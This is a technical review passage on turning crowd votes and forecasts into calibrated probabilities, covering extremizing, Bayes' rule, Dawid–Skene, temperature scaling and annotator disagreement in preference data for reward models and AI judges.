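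Some questions are also close to unpredictable. None of the systems Murphy compared beat chance on stock prices. If a stock is equally likely to rise or fall, a forecast of 0.60 has an expected Brier score of 0.260, and extremizing it to 0.67 raises that score to 0.278.

The models and instructions also differed. Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to be well calibrated and warned it that the scoring would penalize overconfidence, although Alur and colleagues had found such prompt changes largely ineffective. It is also uncertain whether rescaling did any harm. Yuan and colleagues tested whether their method significantly beat rescaling, but not whether rescaling was significantly worse than no correction, and the difference was only 0.0025.

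Murphy found little need to extremize or shrink the forecasts. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a correction that fitted a factor and a constant to resolved questions gave no clear improvement. With Kimi K2.5, the same correction gave small gains, which were larger when the model wasn't given the market's forecast. Murphy also tried shrinking the average of five runs more strongly when the runs disagreed, but when the amount of shrinkage was fitted to the data, the best value was zero.

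A developer with resolved questions can also fit a separate weight for each forecaster. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the weights don't have to sum to 1, so in log odds they can extremize or shrink the combined forecast as well as favor the better model. Across 1,121 pairs of AI forecasters on ForecastBench, combining log odds with fitted weights beat or equaled both members of the pair 91% of the time, compared with 61% for equal weights. Peng and colleagues randomly split questions from the same period between fitting and testing, which favors fitted weights. These weights might do worse on later questions, as the fitted factor did on Metaculus.

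### Labels that never resolve

A developer has no safe default without resolved questions for fitting an extremizing factor. If an average of 0.70 is already calibrated, extremizing it to 0.81 adds 0.013 to the expected Brier score. If the event happens 81% of the time, leaving the average at 0.70 adds the same amount.

A factor fitted to other questions can be used, but it is less reliable. Alur and colleagues fitted Platt scaling, which uses the same formula as Turner and colleagues, to a different set of forecasting questions. On ForecastBench, this gave a Brier score of 0.1104, compared with 0.1071 when they fitted it to ForecastBench itself, leaving out each question in turn. Both scores were better than the uncorrected 0.1140. The theoretical factor of 1.73 also did better than the fit from the other questions.

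Borrowing a correction factor from other questions is harder with preference labels. A developer can fit a factor to comparisons with known answers, such as math problems, but annotators may be overconfident about math and too cautious about condolence letters, much as Murphy's forecaster was miscalibrated in different directions on different sources. Without outcomes for the letters, the developer could not detect this mistake or tell when annotators had improved, as Metaculus forecasters did, and no longer needed the correction.

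Developers who have only votes have another reason not to use an extremizing factor from a tournament, because votes don't contain the hedging that the factor partly corrects. They can still fit their own factor if they have a sample of votes on questions with known answers.

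## Evidence from crowd labels with known answers

Researchers have collected votes on many questions with reference answers, such as whether one sentence follows from another. They can check how often the majority is right at each vote share, which shows how to correct the share when the target is the correct answer.

### Bayes' rule for votes

Suppose answers A and B are equally likely to be right, and each annotator independently picks the right one with probability a. If A is right, the probability that k particular annotators vote for A and the other n−k vote for B is a^k × (1−a)^(n−k). If B is right, a and 1−a change places. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds:

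odds that A is right = (a/(1−a))^m, where m = k − (n−k)

The exponent m is the vote margin, which is 4 for seven votes out of ten. An accuracy of 0.6 gives a probability of 0.84. With an accuracy of 0.7, the odds are (7/3)⁴, or 29.6, and the probability is 0.97.

| Votes for A and B | Vote share | Probability if a = 0.6 | Probability if a = 0.7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
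| 2 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 52 and 48 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The probability depends on the margin of votes rather than the share, so a 52 to 48 split is as strong evidence as a 7 to 3 split. In practice, a 52 to 48 split would suggest that the annotators are less than 70% accurate on that question.

A unanimous vote always needs shrinking, because no number of fallible votes makes an answer certain. The seven-to-three vote needs extremizing, with its log odds multiplied by 1.9 if the accuracy a is 0.6 and by 4 if a is 0.7. No single factor can make both corrections, because a unanimous share has infinite log odds, and multiplying them leaves the share at 1.00.

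If one answer is more likely beforehand, the formula also multiplies by the prior odds. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) checked descriptions of what individual units in an image-recognition network respond to. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether images contained a given concept, such as a lizard. The workers were wrong 13% of the time, and the researchers assumed that a concept appears in 1% of images. Each yes vote multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.13, or 6.7. From prior odds of 1 to 99, two yes votes out of two raise the probability to only 0.31, and three out of three raise it to 0.75.

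Oikarinen and colleagues compared averaging, majority voting and Bayes' rule on how accurately each recovered the correlation between a unit's activity and a concept's presence in an image. Bayes' rule with the same 1% prior for every image did about as well as majority voting. Taking each image's prior from an automatic image classifier instead cut the ratings needed for the same accuracy to about a fifth, so most of the gain came from information about the particular image. Their test with real workers covered only five units, all with unambiguous concepts.

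### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Combining votes with Bayes' rule requires knowing each annotator's accuracy. A researcher with an answer key can measure this by counting mistakes. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the accuracies and the answers together without a key. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) explains that both approaches combine votes with the same formula and differ only in how they obtain the error rates.

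The Dawid–Skene method works as follows:

1. Use the vote shares as provisional answers.
2. Compare each annotator's votes with the provisional answers, and estimate how often that annotator gives each label when each answer is right.
3. Apply Bayes' rule with these error rates to get a new probability for every answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

The resulting weights can overturn a majority. If an annotator who is right 90% of the time votes for A, the odds of A go up ninefold. If two annotators who are each right 60% of the time vote for B, each vote divides those odds by 1.5. A then has a probability of 0.80, even though it received only one of the three votes. An annotator who is right half the time has no influence, and a vote from one who is usually wrong counts as evidence for the other answer.

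Dawid–Skene improves most on majority voting when annotators differ a lot. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, who miss true positives more often than they raise false alarms. With three votes per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the labels and majority voting recovered 79.4%. In a simulation without the adversarial annotators, Dawid–Skene's advantage was only 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

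The method also has to estimate many quantities, and *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of the field, notes that their number grows with the number of annotators times the square of the number of options. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) reports that Dawid–Skene is sensitive to wrong assumptions about the annotators, whereas majority voting is robust to them.

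### Vote shares are too cautious and Dawid–Skene is too confident

Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, tested whether the probabilities from such methods match how often the answers are right. They used 39 datasets of human votes with reference answers, covering image labeling, sentiment, language tasks and toxicity. For each method, they grouped items into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the winning answer, and calculated the expected calibration error:

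calibration error = sum over bins of (fraction of items in the bin) × |fraction correct − average confidence|

If every item had a confidence of 0.70 and the winning answer was right 84% of the time, the error would be 14 percentage points. The formula doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low, so Singer and colleagues also plotted accuracy against confidence. Vote shares were underconfident on average. Dawid–Skene was overconfident, as were GLAD, which also estimates each item's difficulty, and CrowdFM, a neural network trained on artificial votes.

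They then corrected each method with temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two options, this multiplies the log odds by 1/T, so a T below 1 extremizes and a T above 1 shrinks. They chose T using separate items with known answers. The table gives average calibration errors in percentage points for all 39 datasets and for the six that had at least 1,000 items and averaged at least ten votes per item.

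| Method | All 39, before | All 39, after | Six largest with many votes, before | Six largest with many votes, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vote share | 11.98 | 10.64 | 12.31 | 4.49 |
| Vote share weighted by agreement with the majority | 10.67 | 10.45 | 10.77 | 4.36 |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.58 | 5.88 | 5.44 | 1.64 |
| GLAD | 13.69 | 6.06 | 4.90 | 1.74 |
| CrowdFM | 12.50 | 4.26 | 5.11 | 1.50 |

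Across all the datasets, vote shares and Dawid–Skene started with similar errors in opposite directions. Temperature scaling more than halved the error of Dawid–Skene but barely improved the vote shares. Unanimous votes are a likely reason, because temperature scaling leaves a share of 1.00 unchanged. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time, they all agree on 37% of items, and the answer they agree on is right 93% of the time, so the share should be 0.93. In the six datasets with many items and votes, where unanimity is stronger evidence, scaling removed nearly two thirds of the vote shares' error.

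Singer and colleagues reduced the vote shares' error further by averaging each share with the Dawid–Skene probability before temperature scaling, giving the share twice the weight. The error fell to 8.48 points across all datasets and 1.92 points in the six datasets. For Dawid–Skene, scaling alone was better on average than mixing first.

In one of the datasets, 164 non-expert annotators judged whether a short text implies a given statement, with ten votes on each of 800 pairs. The calibration error was 16.9 points for the vote share and 6.8 for Dawid–Skene. The majority was right on about 92% of the pairs, so if the vote share was too cautious throughout, the average winning share was about 0.75. Moving 0.75 to 0.92 takes an extremizing factor of about 2.2. Dawid–Skene's correction toward 0 and 1 clearly improved the probabilities on this task, even though the method overshoots on average.

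Collecting more votes doesn't make the vote share calibrated. Singer and colleagues prove that, as a crowd of independent annotators grows, the right answer's share approaches the annotators' average accuracy. If that average is 70%, the share stays near 0.70 while the majority becomes almost certain to be right, so the calibration error approaches 30 percentage points. The error disappears in a large crowd only if the annotators' average accuracy is close to 100%. Bayes' rule, by contrast, gives calibrated probabilities for a crowd of any size if its assumptions and the accuracies it uses are correct.

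### Why Dawid–Skene overshoots

Dawid–Skene assumes that annotators make independent errors. Suppose ten annotators who are each right 60% of the time are really five pairs whose members always vote alike. An eight-to-two vote is then equivalent to four independent votes against one, so the majority label has a probability of 0.77 of being correct. Bayes' rule gives 0.92 if all ten votes are treated as independent. The method may also overestimate the annotators' accuracy, because it has no answer key and estimates accuracy only from how much they agree with one another.

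*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three annotators in which a method that assumes independence assigns the wrong answer a probability close to 1, despite using the correct error rate for each annotator. The paper proposes models that include dependence between annotators. If annotators influence one another's votes in the same way whichever answer is right, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for redundant agreement.

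If the dependence between judges' votes varies with the correct answer, how much they agree is evidence about that answer. In one constructed case, each judge votes yes half the time whatever the correct answer is, but the judges tend to vote alike only when it is yes. A lopsided vote in either direction is then evidence for yes, which a weighted vote count can't capture. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their approach with six AI judges on relevance, toxicity and summary quality, and it outperformed the classical methods.

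The other doubtful assumption is that an annotator is equally accurate on every item. Suppose half the questions are easy and annotators get them right 95% of the time, while the other half are hard and they get them right 55% of the time. Using their average accuracy of 75%, Bayes' rule gives the majority answer in a seven-to-three vote a 0.99 probability of being right. But easy questions rarely split seven to three, so this one is probably hard, and the correct probability is 0.70, the same as the majority's share of the vote.

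GLAD estimates each item's difficulty, but its average calibration error was no lower than Dawid–Skene's. Difficulty is hard to estimate from only a few votes per item. Lack of data may also contribute to Dawid–Skene's overconfidence. Its error before scaling was 5.44 points in the six datasets with many items and votes, compared with 13.58 points across all 39.

These causes help explain why shrinking works so well after Dawid–Skene. In the example of the five pairs, counting every vote twice doubles the log odds, and a temperature of 2 undoes this by halving them. A single temperature can remove much of the average excess confidence, but it can't correct every item exactly, because items differ in difficulty and in how correlated their votes are.

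The vote share of AI judges may not need extremizing. Singer and colleagues gave the same 800 text pairs to eleven small language models. The models' vote share had a calibration error of about 2 points, compared with about 9 for Dawid–Skene. Correlated errors could explain this, since they make a large majority of AI judges less reliable than an equally large majority of independent voters.

Temperature scaling then raised the vote share's error from 2.0 to 11.9 points. It chooses T to minimize log loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability given to the correct answer. A few unanimous mistakes can dominate this measure, which may be why the error rose. The result comes from one dataset, but it shows that fitting a correction to known answers doesn't guarantee better calibration.

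### Soft labels and the models trained on them

*Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift* (Wright and Augenstein, 2025) compares seven ways of turning votes into soft labels. One, softmax normalization, makes each option's probability proportional to e raised to its number of votes. With two options, the odds for the one leading by m votes are e^m, which is what Bayes' rule gives if every annotator has an accuracy of 0.73. Softmax normalization needs no answer key or estimates of individual skill.

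The table shows the log loss of the labels themselves against the reference answers, where lower is better.

| Soft label | Text implication | Parts of speech | Toxicity | Images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vote share | 0.355 | 1.004 | 0.462 | 0.072 |
| Softmax of votes | 0.273 | 0.834 | 0.826 | 0.051 |
| GLAD | 0.235 | 1.174 | 0.940 | 0.057 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.323 | 1.325 | 0.900 | 0.059 |
| Average of all seven methods | 0.226 | 0.871 | 0.487 | 0.046 |

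On the three tasks with expert answers, the softmax labels beat the vote share. Some of this gain comes from shrinking rather than extremizing, since softmax lowers the share from 1 to 0.95 when all three votes agree. Log loss heavily penalizes a label that gives the correct answer zero probability, as the raw vote share does whenever nobody voted for that answer.

The result reverses on the toxicity data. The vote share had about half the log loss of Dawid–Skene, and its leading label matched the reference answer on 78.4% of comments, compared with 75.6% for Dawid–Skene. The reference answer is the majority verdict of a broad pool of raters, while the soft labels come from raters recruited from particular groups, including African American and LGBTQ people. Extremizing moved the soft labels closer to certainty on verdicts that the broad pool often didn't share.

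Wright and Augenstein then trained models on the labels and tested them on text or images from another source or, for toxicity, on labels from the broad pool. The best labels did not always produce the best models. On toxicity, models trained on vote shares had a log loss of 0.613, worse than the 0.472 for Dawid–Skene labels and the 0.459 for hard majority labels. On images, vote shares did better, with a log loss of 0.488, compared with 0.522 for Dawid–Skene labels and 0.527 for hard majority labels. These scores were calculated after temperature scaling on part of the test data, so they mostly exclude errors that could be fixed by rescaling the logits by a single factor.

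Across the four tasks, Dawid–Skene labels most often gave significantly better classifications than other labels, but they ranked second to last for the quality of the models' probabilities. The average of all seven labels gave the lowest log loss on the three text tasks and was the only soft label to beat hard majority labels on all four tasks. The differences on text implication were not significant because the models had only 800 training examples.

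### A check on labels from few votes

Preference datasets with several votes per pair usually have only three to five. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* uses a similar number on a contested subject, with three to six votes on whether each of 1,200 TikTok comments is anti-immigrant. An expert relabeled 120 of the comments without seeing the votes and agreed with the majority on 96.3% of the 81 unanimous comments and 71.8% of the 39 split ones.

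Most of the 1,200 comments had three votes, so the winning label's raw share was usually 1.00 or 0.67. Adding one imaginary vote to each side changes these shares to 0.80 and 0.60, which are further from the rates at which the expert agreed with the winning label. If each voter is right 72% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the observed rate of agreement for split comments and predicts 94% for unanimous ones, close to the observed rate. But 39 split comments are too few to be conclusive, because the true rate for such comments could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 83%.

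The study also scored classifiers against both shrunk vote shares and Dawid–Skene probabilities. With either reference, classifiers trained on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 beat those trained on 3,800 human labels for three of the four underlying language models. The lead in F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.003 to 0.032 with shrunk shares and 0.024 to 0.057 with Dawid–Skene. The choice of correction affected the size of the measured lead more than which classifiers scored higher.

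### Preference pairs without a reference answer

All of these tests need a reference answer, which many preference pairs lack. For pairs that differ on a matter of fact, experts can supply answers for a sample. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) did this for skin photographs in *CleanPatrick*. They used a model of annotator skill to combine 496,377 votes from 933 medical crowd workers, then asked medical experts to judge a subsample.

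Dawid–Skene can estimate annotators' accuracy without reference answers, but only if their votes overlap. If each pair of responses has a single vote, there is no agreement from which to estimate accuracy. Even with overlapping votes, the model can treat a difference in taste as a lack of skill. Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer the more detailed response and 30% always prefer the shorter one. Dawid–Skene would estimate that the second group is almost always wrong and count each of their votes for a short response as evidence that the detailed one is better.

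## Evidence on why annotators disagree

When seven annotators prefer response A and three prefer B, the three may have different tastes, have clicked carelessly, know something the others don't, or have understood the request differently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, traces it to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic from random variation. Unlike random differences, systematic ones tend to reappear when the same people vote again.

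### What each cause implies for the label

| Cause of the split | Target: population's share | Target: correct answer | Target: considered preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Keep the share, and shrink it if votes are few | No single answer to estimate | Keep the share, and shrink it if votes are few |
| Carelessness or a change of mind | Undo random flips, which extremizes | Use Bayes' rule with measured accuracy | Undo flips if they are random |
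| Unequal knowledge | Keep the share | Give informed annotators more weight | Inform everyone and ask again |
| Ambiguous instructions | Average over the readings people have | Make one label per reading | Clarify the request and ask again |

If 30% of people simply want shorter answers, 0.70 is the correct label for the share of the population that prefers the longer one. Extremizing it to 0.81 would put the minority at 19%, understating it by more than a third.

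Changes of mind are harder to classify than slips. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A on 75% of occasions may have a real but weak preference for it. If the training target is meant to capture what people choose on a typical occasion, these reversals are part of what it should capture and need no correction.

The majority can be wrong when annotators differ in knowledge. If nine of ten annotators prefer response A, but the tenth is a pharmacist who rejects it because it recommends a dangerous dose, neither extremizing nor shrinking the aggregate will reverse the preference for A.

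### How often annotators disagree, and about what

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair of responses as divided if annotators preferred different ones and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. Divided pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so it overstates how much annotators agreed.

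The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded likely causes of the disagreement. A pair could have more than one cause, so the percentages in each column add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
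| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

In one underspecified request, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's strengths, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. The user could have wanted either.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator errors. Their method can't fully establish this, because careless votes can't be detected from the responses. Most pairs of responses differ somewhat in length or format, so a reader can usually find a difference in taste that would explain a disagreement. Also, when three of the researchers separately sorted the same examples by cause, they agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.6).

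Other evidence suggests that disagreement often comes from the material being labeled. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models with human coders across 14 studies in which people classified texts. Models disagreed with a human coder mostly on texts that also divided the other humans, and they disagreed more with one another on those texts. Random slips alone wouldn't concentrate human disagreement on the same texts that divide the models. But the pattern doesn't show whether those texts were ambiguous or just difficult, and classifying a text is a different task from choosing between two responses.

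How strongly annotators say they prefer a response also helps predict whether others will agree. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that in HelpSteer3, an annotator was more likely to agree with the others' unanimous choice when the others preferred it strongly. Three votes for "slightly better" are therefore weaker evidence than three for "much better".

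### How much evidence annotators share

Forecasters' averages need extremizing largely because forecasters have different information, but annotators all read the same prompt and the same two responses. In the partial-information model, if ten people share 90% of their information, extremizing raises their average of 0.70 only to 0.72.

Private knowledge matters more when annotators can't judge the responses just by reading them, such as when they have to know whether code runs or a date is right. When Zhang and colleagues sorted divided pairs, errors played a part in 14% and 24% of them. Even in those pairs, annotators may all have noticed the error but disagreed about how much it mattered. On this evidence, private knowledge explains a minority of disagreements.

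Additional votes are still useful because people can misread the same text in different ways, and a second reader may catch what the first one missed. The main reason to extremize preference votes is therefore to correct for random mistakes, and the right amount depends on how often people make them.

### How often people reverse their own choices

Researchers can measure random mistakes by asking people to judge the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to stored personal information and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

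If a person has one true preference and enters the opposite at a rate e on each occasion, independently, the two choices match with this probability:

agreement = (1−e)² + e²

| First choice | Preferred the same response again | Agreement | Implied flip rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 15% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 29% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 20% |

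If 20% of labels are flipped, correcting for the flips raises a share of 0.70 to 0.83, which is equivalent to extremizing by a factor of 1.9. The factor from forecasting theory is slightly smaller, at 1.73, and has a different justification.

The estimate is very uncertain because, even if all 75 repeats were independent, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 57% to 78%. The flip rate would then be between 13% and 32%, and the corrected label could be from 0.77 to an impossible value above 1. The scale also included "about the same", so some of the 24 changed answers may have involved ties rather than reversals. People may also have had good reasons to change their minds.

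*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice. The researchers secretly swapped four choices for each of 50 annotators, and 39 people missed all four, so at least 78% of the 200 swaps went undetected. Some participants justified the swapped choice with reasons that fitted their original one. The 78% figure doesn't measure how often annotators would change their minds, since people who miss a swap might still make their original choice if asked again. But the experiment suggests that asking annotators to confirm their recorded choices is a poor way to find mistakes.

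Averages can be stable even when individual choices are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI responses, repeatedly split its annotations into random halves and compared the preferences estimated from each. The reliability was 0.966 when the ads were unlabeled and 0.975 when they were labeled. This high reliability can't rule out that annotators often flip their choices, because flips pull the share choosing each option toward one half by about the same amount in every large sample.

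### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues' finding that filtering changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts comes from data that Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, collected. In that study, 100 people rated the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to measure inconsistency indirectly. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated:

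inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / expected variance for random sets of that person's ratings

A ratio of 1 means a person's ratings within a theme were no more alike than ratings picked at random. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median ratio. They then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict, using 50 as the cutoff for harm.

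Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts compared with drawing from all of them, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. If the simulation used all 150 prompts, these are 11.3% and 7.3%, and the published 18.6% appears to be their sum. Removing the less consistent half would then have changed about 11% of verdicts. The 13.2-point shift in average ratings is the gap between the two halves, so removing either half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

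The ratio may also penalize careful annotators, because someone who scores mild requests about self-harm low and dangerous ones high will have a high variance within that theme. Li and colleagues chose prompts across the whole range of harm, and 64% came from the middle three of eleven levels, where verdicts are easiest to flip. Filtering would probably change fewer verdicts in a dataset with more obvious cases.

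The more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and average rating was −0.65. Extremizing or shrinking around a fixed reference point can't undo this one-directional shift, because both methods move ratings above and below that point in opposite directions.

It would also be hard to screen for inconsistent annotators in advance, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. In separate models by Li and colleagues, annotators' traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in the harm ratings themselves, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%.

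The wording of a prompt can shift a whole group's ratings. Two prompts in the dataset were differently worded versions of the same question, how to run a nuclear reactor dangerously while bypassing its safety systems. Their average ratings were 79.6 and 64.7, and 24% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. Collecting more ratings of either version would not remove the gap between the averages.

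Ghafouri and colleagues looked for exact repeats in PRISM, another dataset of human ratings, and found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points differently. They judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes, answers from people with no real preference. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Of the remaining cases, 14 looked like preferences formed on the spot, four like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled view. Because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases, these counts don't show how common each type is among all ratings.

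### What repeat votes can identify

Repeat votes can separate lasting differences between people from changes within one person. Let S be how often people repeat their own choice, and T how often two different people agree. If a person's two votes are independent given their underlying tendency to choose A, then:

fraction of vote variation from lasting differences = (S − T) / (1 − T)

The fraction is 1 if people always repeat their own judgments and 0 if they agree with themselves no more often than with others. With S at 0.80 and T at 0.65, it is 0.43. Both rates have to come from the same kind of comparison, so a developer can't take S from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and T from MultiPref.

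Liu and colleagues use repeats to test whether annotators behave as the standard model assumes. In their coin-flip model of inattention, η is the fraction of pairs that an annotator judges carefully. Even careful annotators sometimes change their answers, which a second parameter, δ, represents. Two labels from the same person then match with probability:

agreement = 1/2 + η(1−δ)/2

Liu and colleagues compare measuring annotators' self-agreement with checking them against an expert. Suppose the annotator and the expert would each choose A with probability 0.70 when judging carefully. They would agree 58% of the time if the annotator is always careful, and 56.4% if the annotator is careful on 80% of pairs. With δ at 0.1, the annotator's self-agreement in those two cases would be 95% and 86%, which are much easier to tell apart. Liu and colleagues estimate that even an ideal expert check would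 need 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator on three of four real datasets.

This advantage depends on δ being small, which repeats alone can't show. If the formula applies to the 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, η(1−δ) is 0.36. The participants could have been careful on only 36% of pairs and never changed a careful answer, or been careful on every pair and often changed their minds.

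The form of carelessness matters too. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) considers a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the score gap is multiplied by an annotator's commitment, from 0 for random votes to 1 for the ideal annotator. Correcting for a commitment of 0.58 would mean multiplying the log odds by about 1.7. Pairs with an obvious answer can help show whether this model fits better than one in which annotators sometimes flip coins. If annotators flip coins on a fifth of pairs, even a unanimous preference produces a vote share of only 0.90. With a commitment of 0.8, a true share of 0.99 falls only to about 0.98.

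Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That many repeats can give a useful estimate of self-agreement for a large group, but not for one person. With 20 repeats, someone whose true self-agreement is 68% would score below 58% or above 78% about a third of the time.

Asking annotators to judge the same responses again doesn't show why their disagreements persist. People with different tastes, knowledge or readings of "helpful" can all repeat their choices. Someone who always picks the response on the left will also repeat their choices, unless the developer swaps the order. People who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

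Asking annotators for their reasons can help distinguish mistakes from differences of opinion. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators explained their labels for 500 pairs of sentences, then judged whether their own and one another's explanations supported the labels. A label that the annotator later rejects is probably a mistake. The study found that errors are often hard to notice among legitimate variation.

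Pairwise votes also leave the mix of tastes uncertain. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Votes on every pair split evenly, and B is the compromise that nobody ranks last. If the rankings are instead B, A, C and C, A, B, votes on every pair still split evenly, but A is the compromise. If each person votes on only one pair, the votes can't distinguish these populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying such a mix requires people to rank three or more responses.

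### Evidence about a fact or expression of preference

If annotation is evidence about a fact, a dissenting vote may be a mistake. The best argument for this view is that people can be wrong by their own standards. Someone who prefers a response because it seems accurate will usually change their mind on learning that its main claim is false. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's ratings of correctness agreed almost perfectly with their ratings of overall quality. Discussion can also resolve disagreements, as it did for the researchers who reached about 95% agreement on summaries. On this view, developers should hire knowledgeable annotators, treat low agreement as a warning and often extremize the vote.

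On one view, annotation expresses a preference, so the annotator is the authority on the answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives this view its best support, because the participants judged responses to their own questions. Under ordinary instructions to the model, they preferred the personalized response in 38.7% of comparisons and the other response in 41.9%. An AI judge that could see the participants' stored information predicted only 59.6% of their clear preferences. If participants had randomly chosen against their true preferences 15% of the time, a judge that knew those preferences would still have predicted about 85% of their choices. Random errors at that rate don't fully explain the judge's failures, and the judge may not have known what each person wanted.

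Coyne argues that when annotators represent a population's preferences, agreement between them is the wrong test of quality, since a varied population should disagree. These annotators need to be representative rather than expert. On this view, extremizing would make a real minority look smaller than it is.

Ghafouri and colleagues dispute the assumption, shared by both views, that every vote contains a judgment worth combining. They would exclude or downweight votes between two greetings if nobody had a real preference, instead of correcting the vote share.

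Many comparisons mix facts and tastes, so Coyne recommends asking about them separately. A developer could ask which response is more accurate, then which one the annotator would rather receive. Bayes' rule suits the accuracy votes, while the preference votes are better summarized as the share of annotators who prefer each response, corrected for flipped votes and small samples. If the developer asks only which response is better, they can't tell from a seven-to-three vote how many annotators were judging accuracy and how many were giving a preference.

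## Evidence from reward models and AI judges trained to match vote shares

When the target is the share of a population that prefers one option in a pair, researchers can compare a model's predicted probabilities with the split of votes on new pairs. They train the model with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score or cross-entropy loss, whose expected value is best when the model reports the true probability. If 70% of people prefer A and the model predicts a probability q that a random person does, its expected Brier score is (q − 0.70)² + 0.21. This is lowest at q = 0.70 even though every vote is 0 or 1, so in theory the votes need no correction.

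### Ten votes on each prompt or one

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to state the probability that people would prefer response B to response A. They tried two training methods, each with 50,000 votes. Supervised learning used 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, and the judge learned to write out the vote share. Reinforcement learning used 50,000 prompts with one vote each. The judge wrote a probability p and received a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 for a vote for B and 0 for a vote for A. They also tried a logarithmic reward.

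The table shows results on 1,000 new prompts with ten votes each. Squared error is the mean squared gap between the judge's probability and the vote share. Temperature scaling only rescales the original judge's log odds.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B, squared error | Gemma-2-9B, calibration error | Qwen-2.5-7B, squared error | Qwen-2.5-7B, calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original judge | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
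| Original judge, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Supervised, ten votes per prompt | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Brier reward, one vote per prompt | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| Logarithmic reward, one vote per prompt | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.147 |

Single votes with the Brier reward came closest to the vote shares for both models. Li and colleagues credit the greater variety of prompts, but the training method also differed, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The supervised method is also at a disadvantage because it trains the judge to reproduce the text of a label. If the label is 0.7, its loss doesn't count 0.8 as a smaller error than 0.1. A judge that writes the most likely label will also lean toward the extremes. When the true share is 0.95, for example, ten voters are unanimous 60% of the time, so the most common label is 1.00.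 Training on each dataset with the Brier reward would have been a fairer test.

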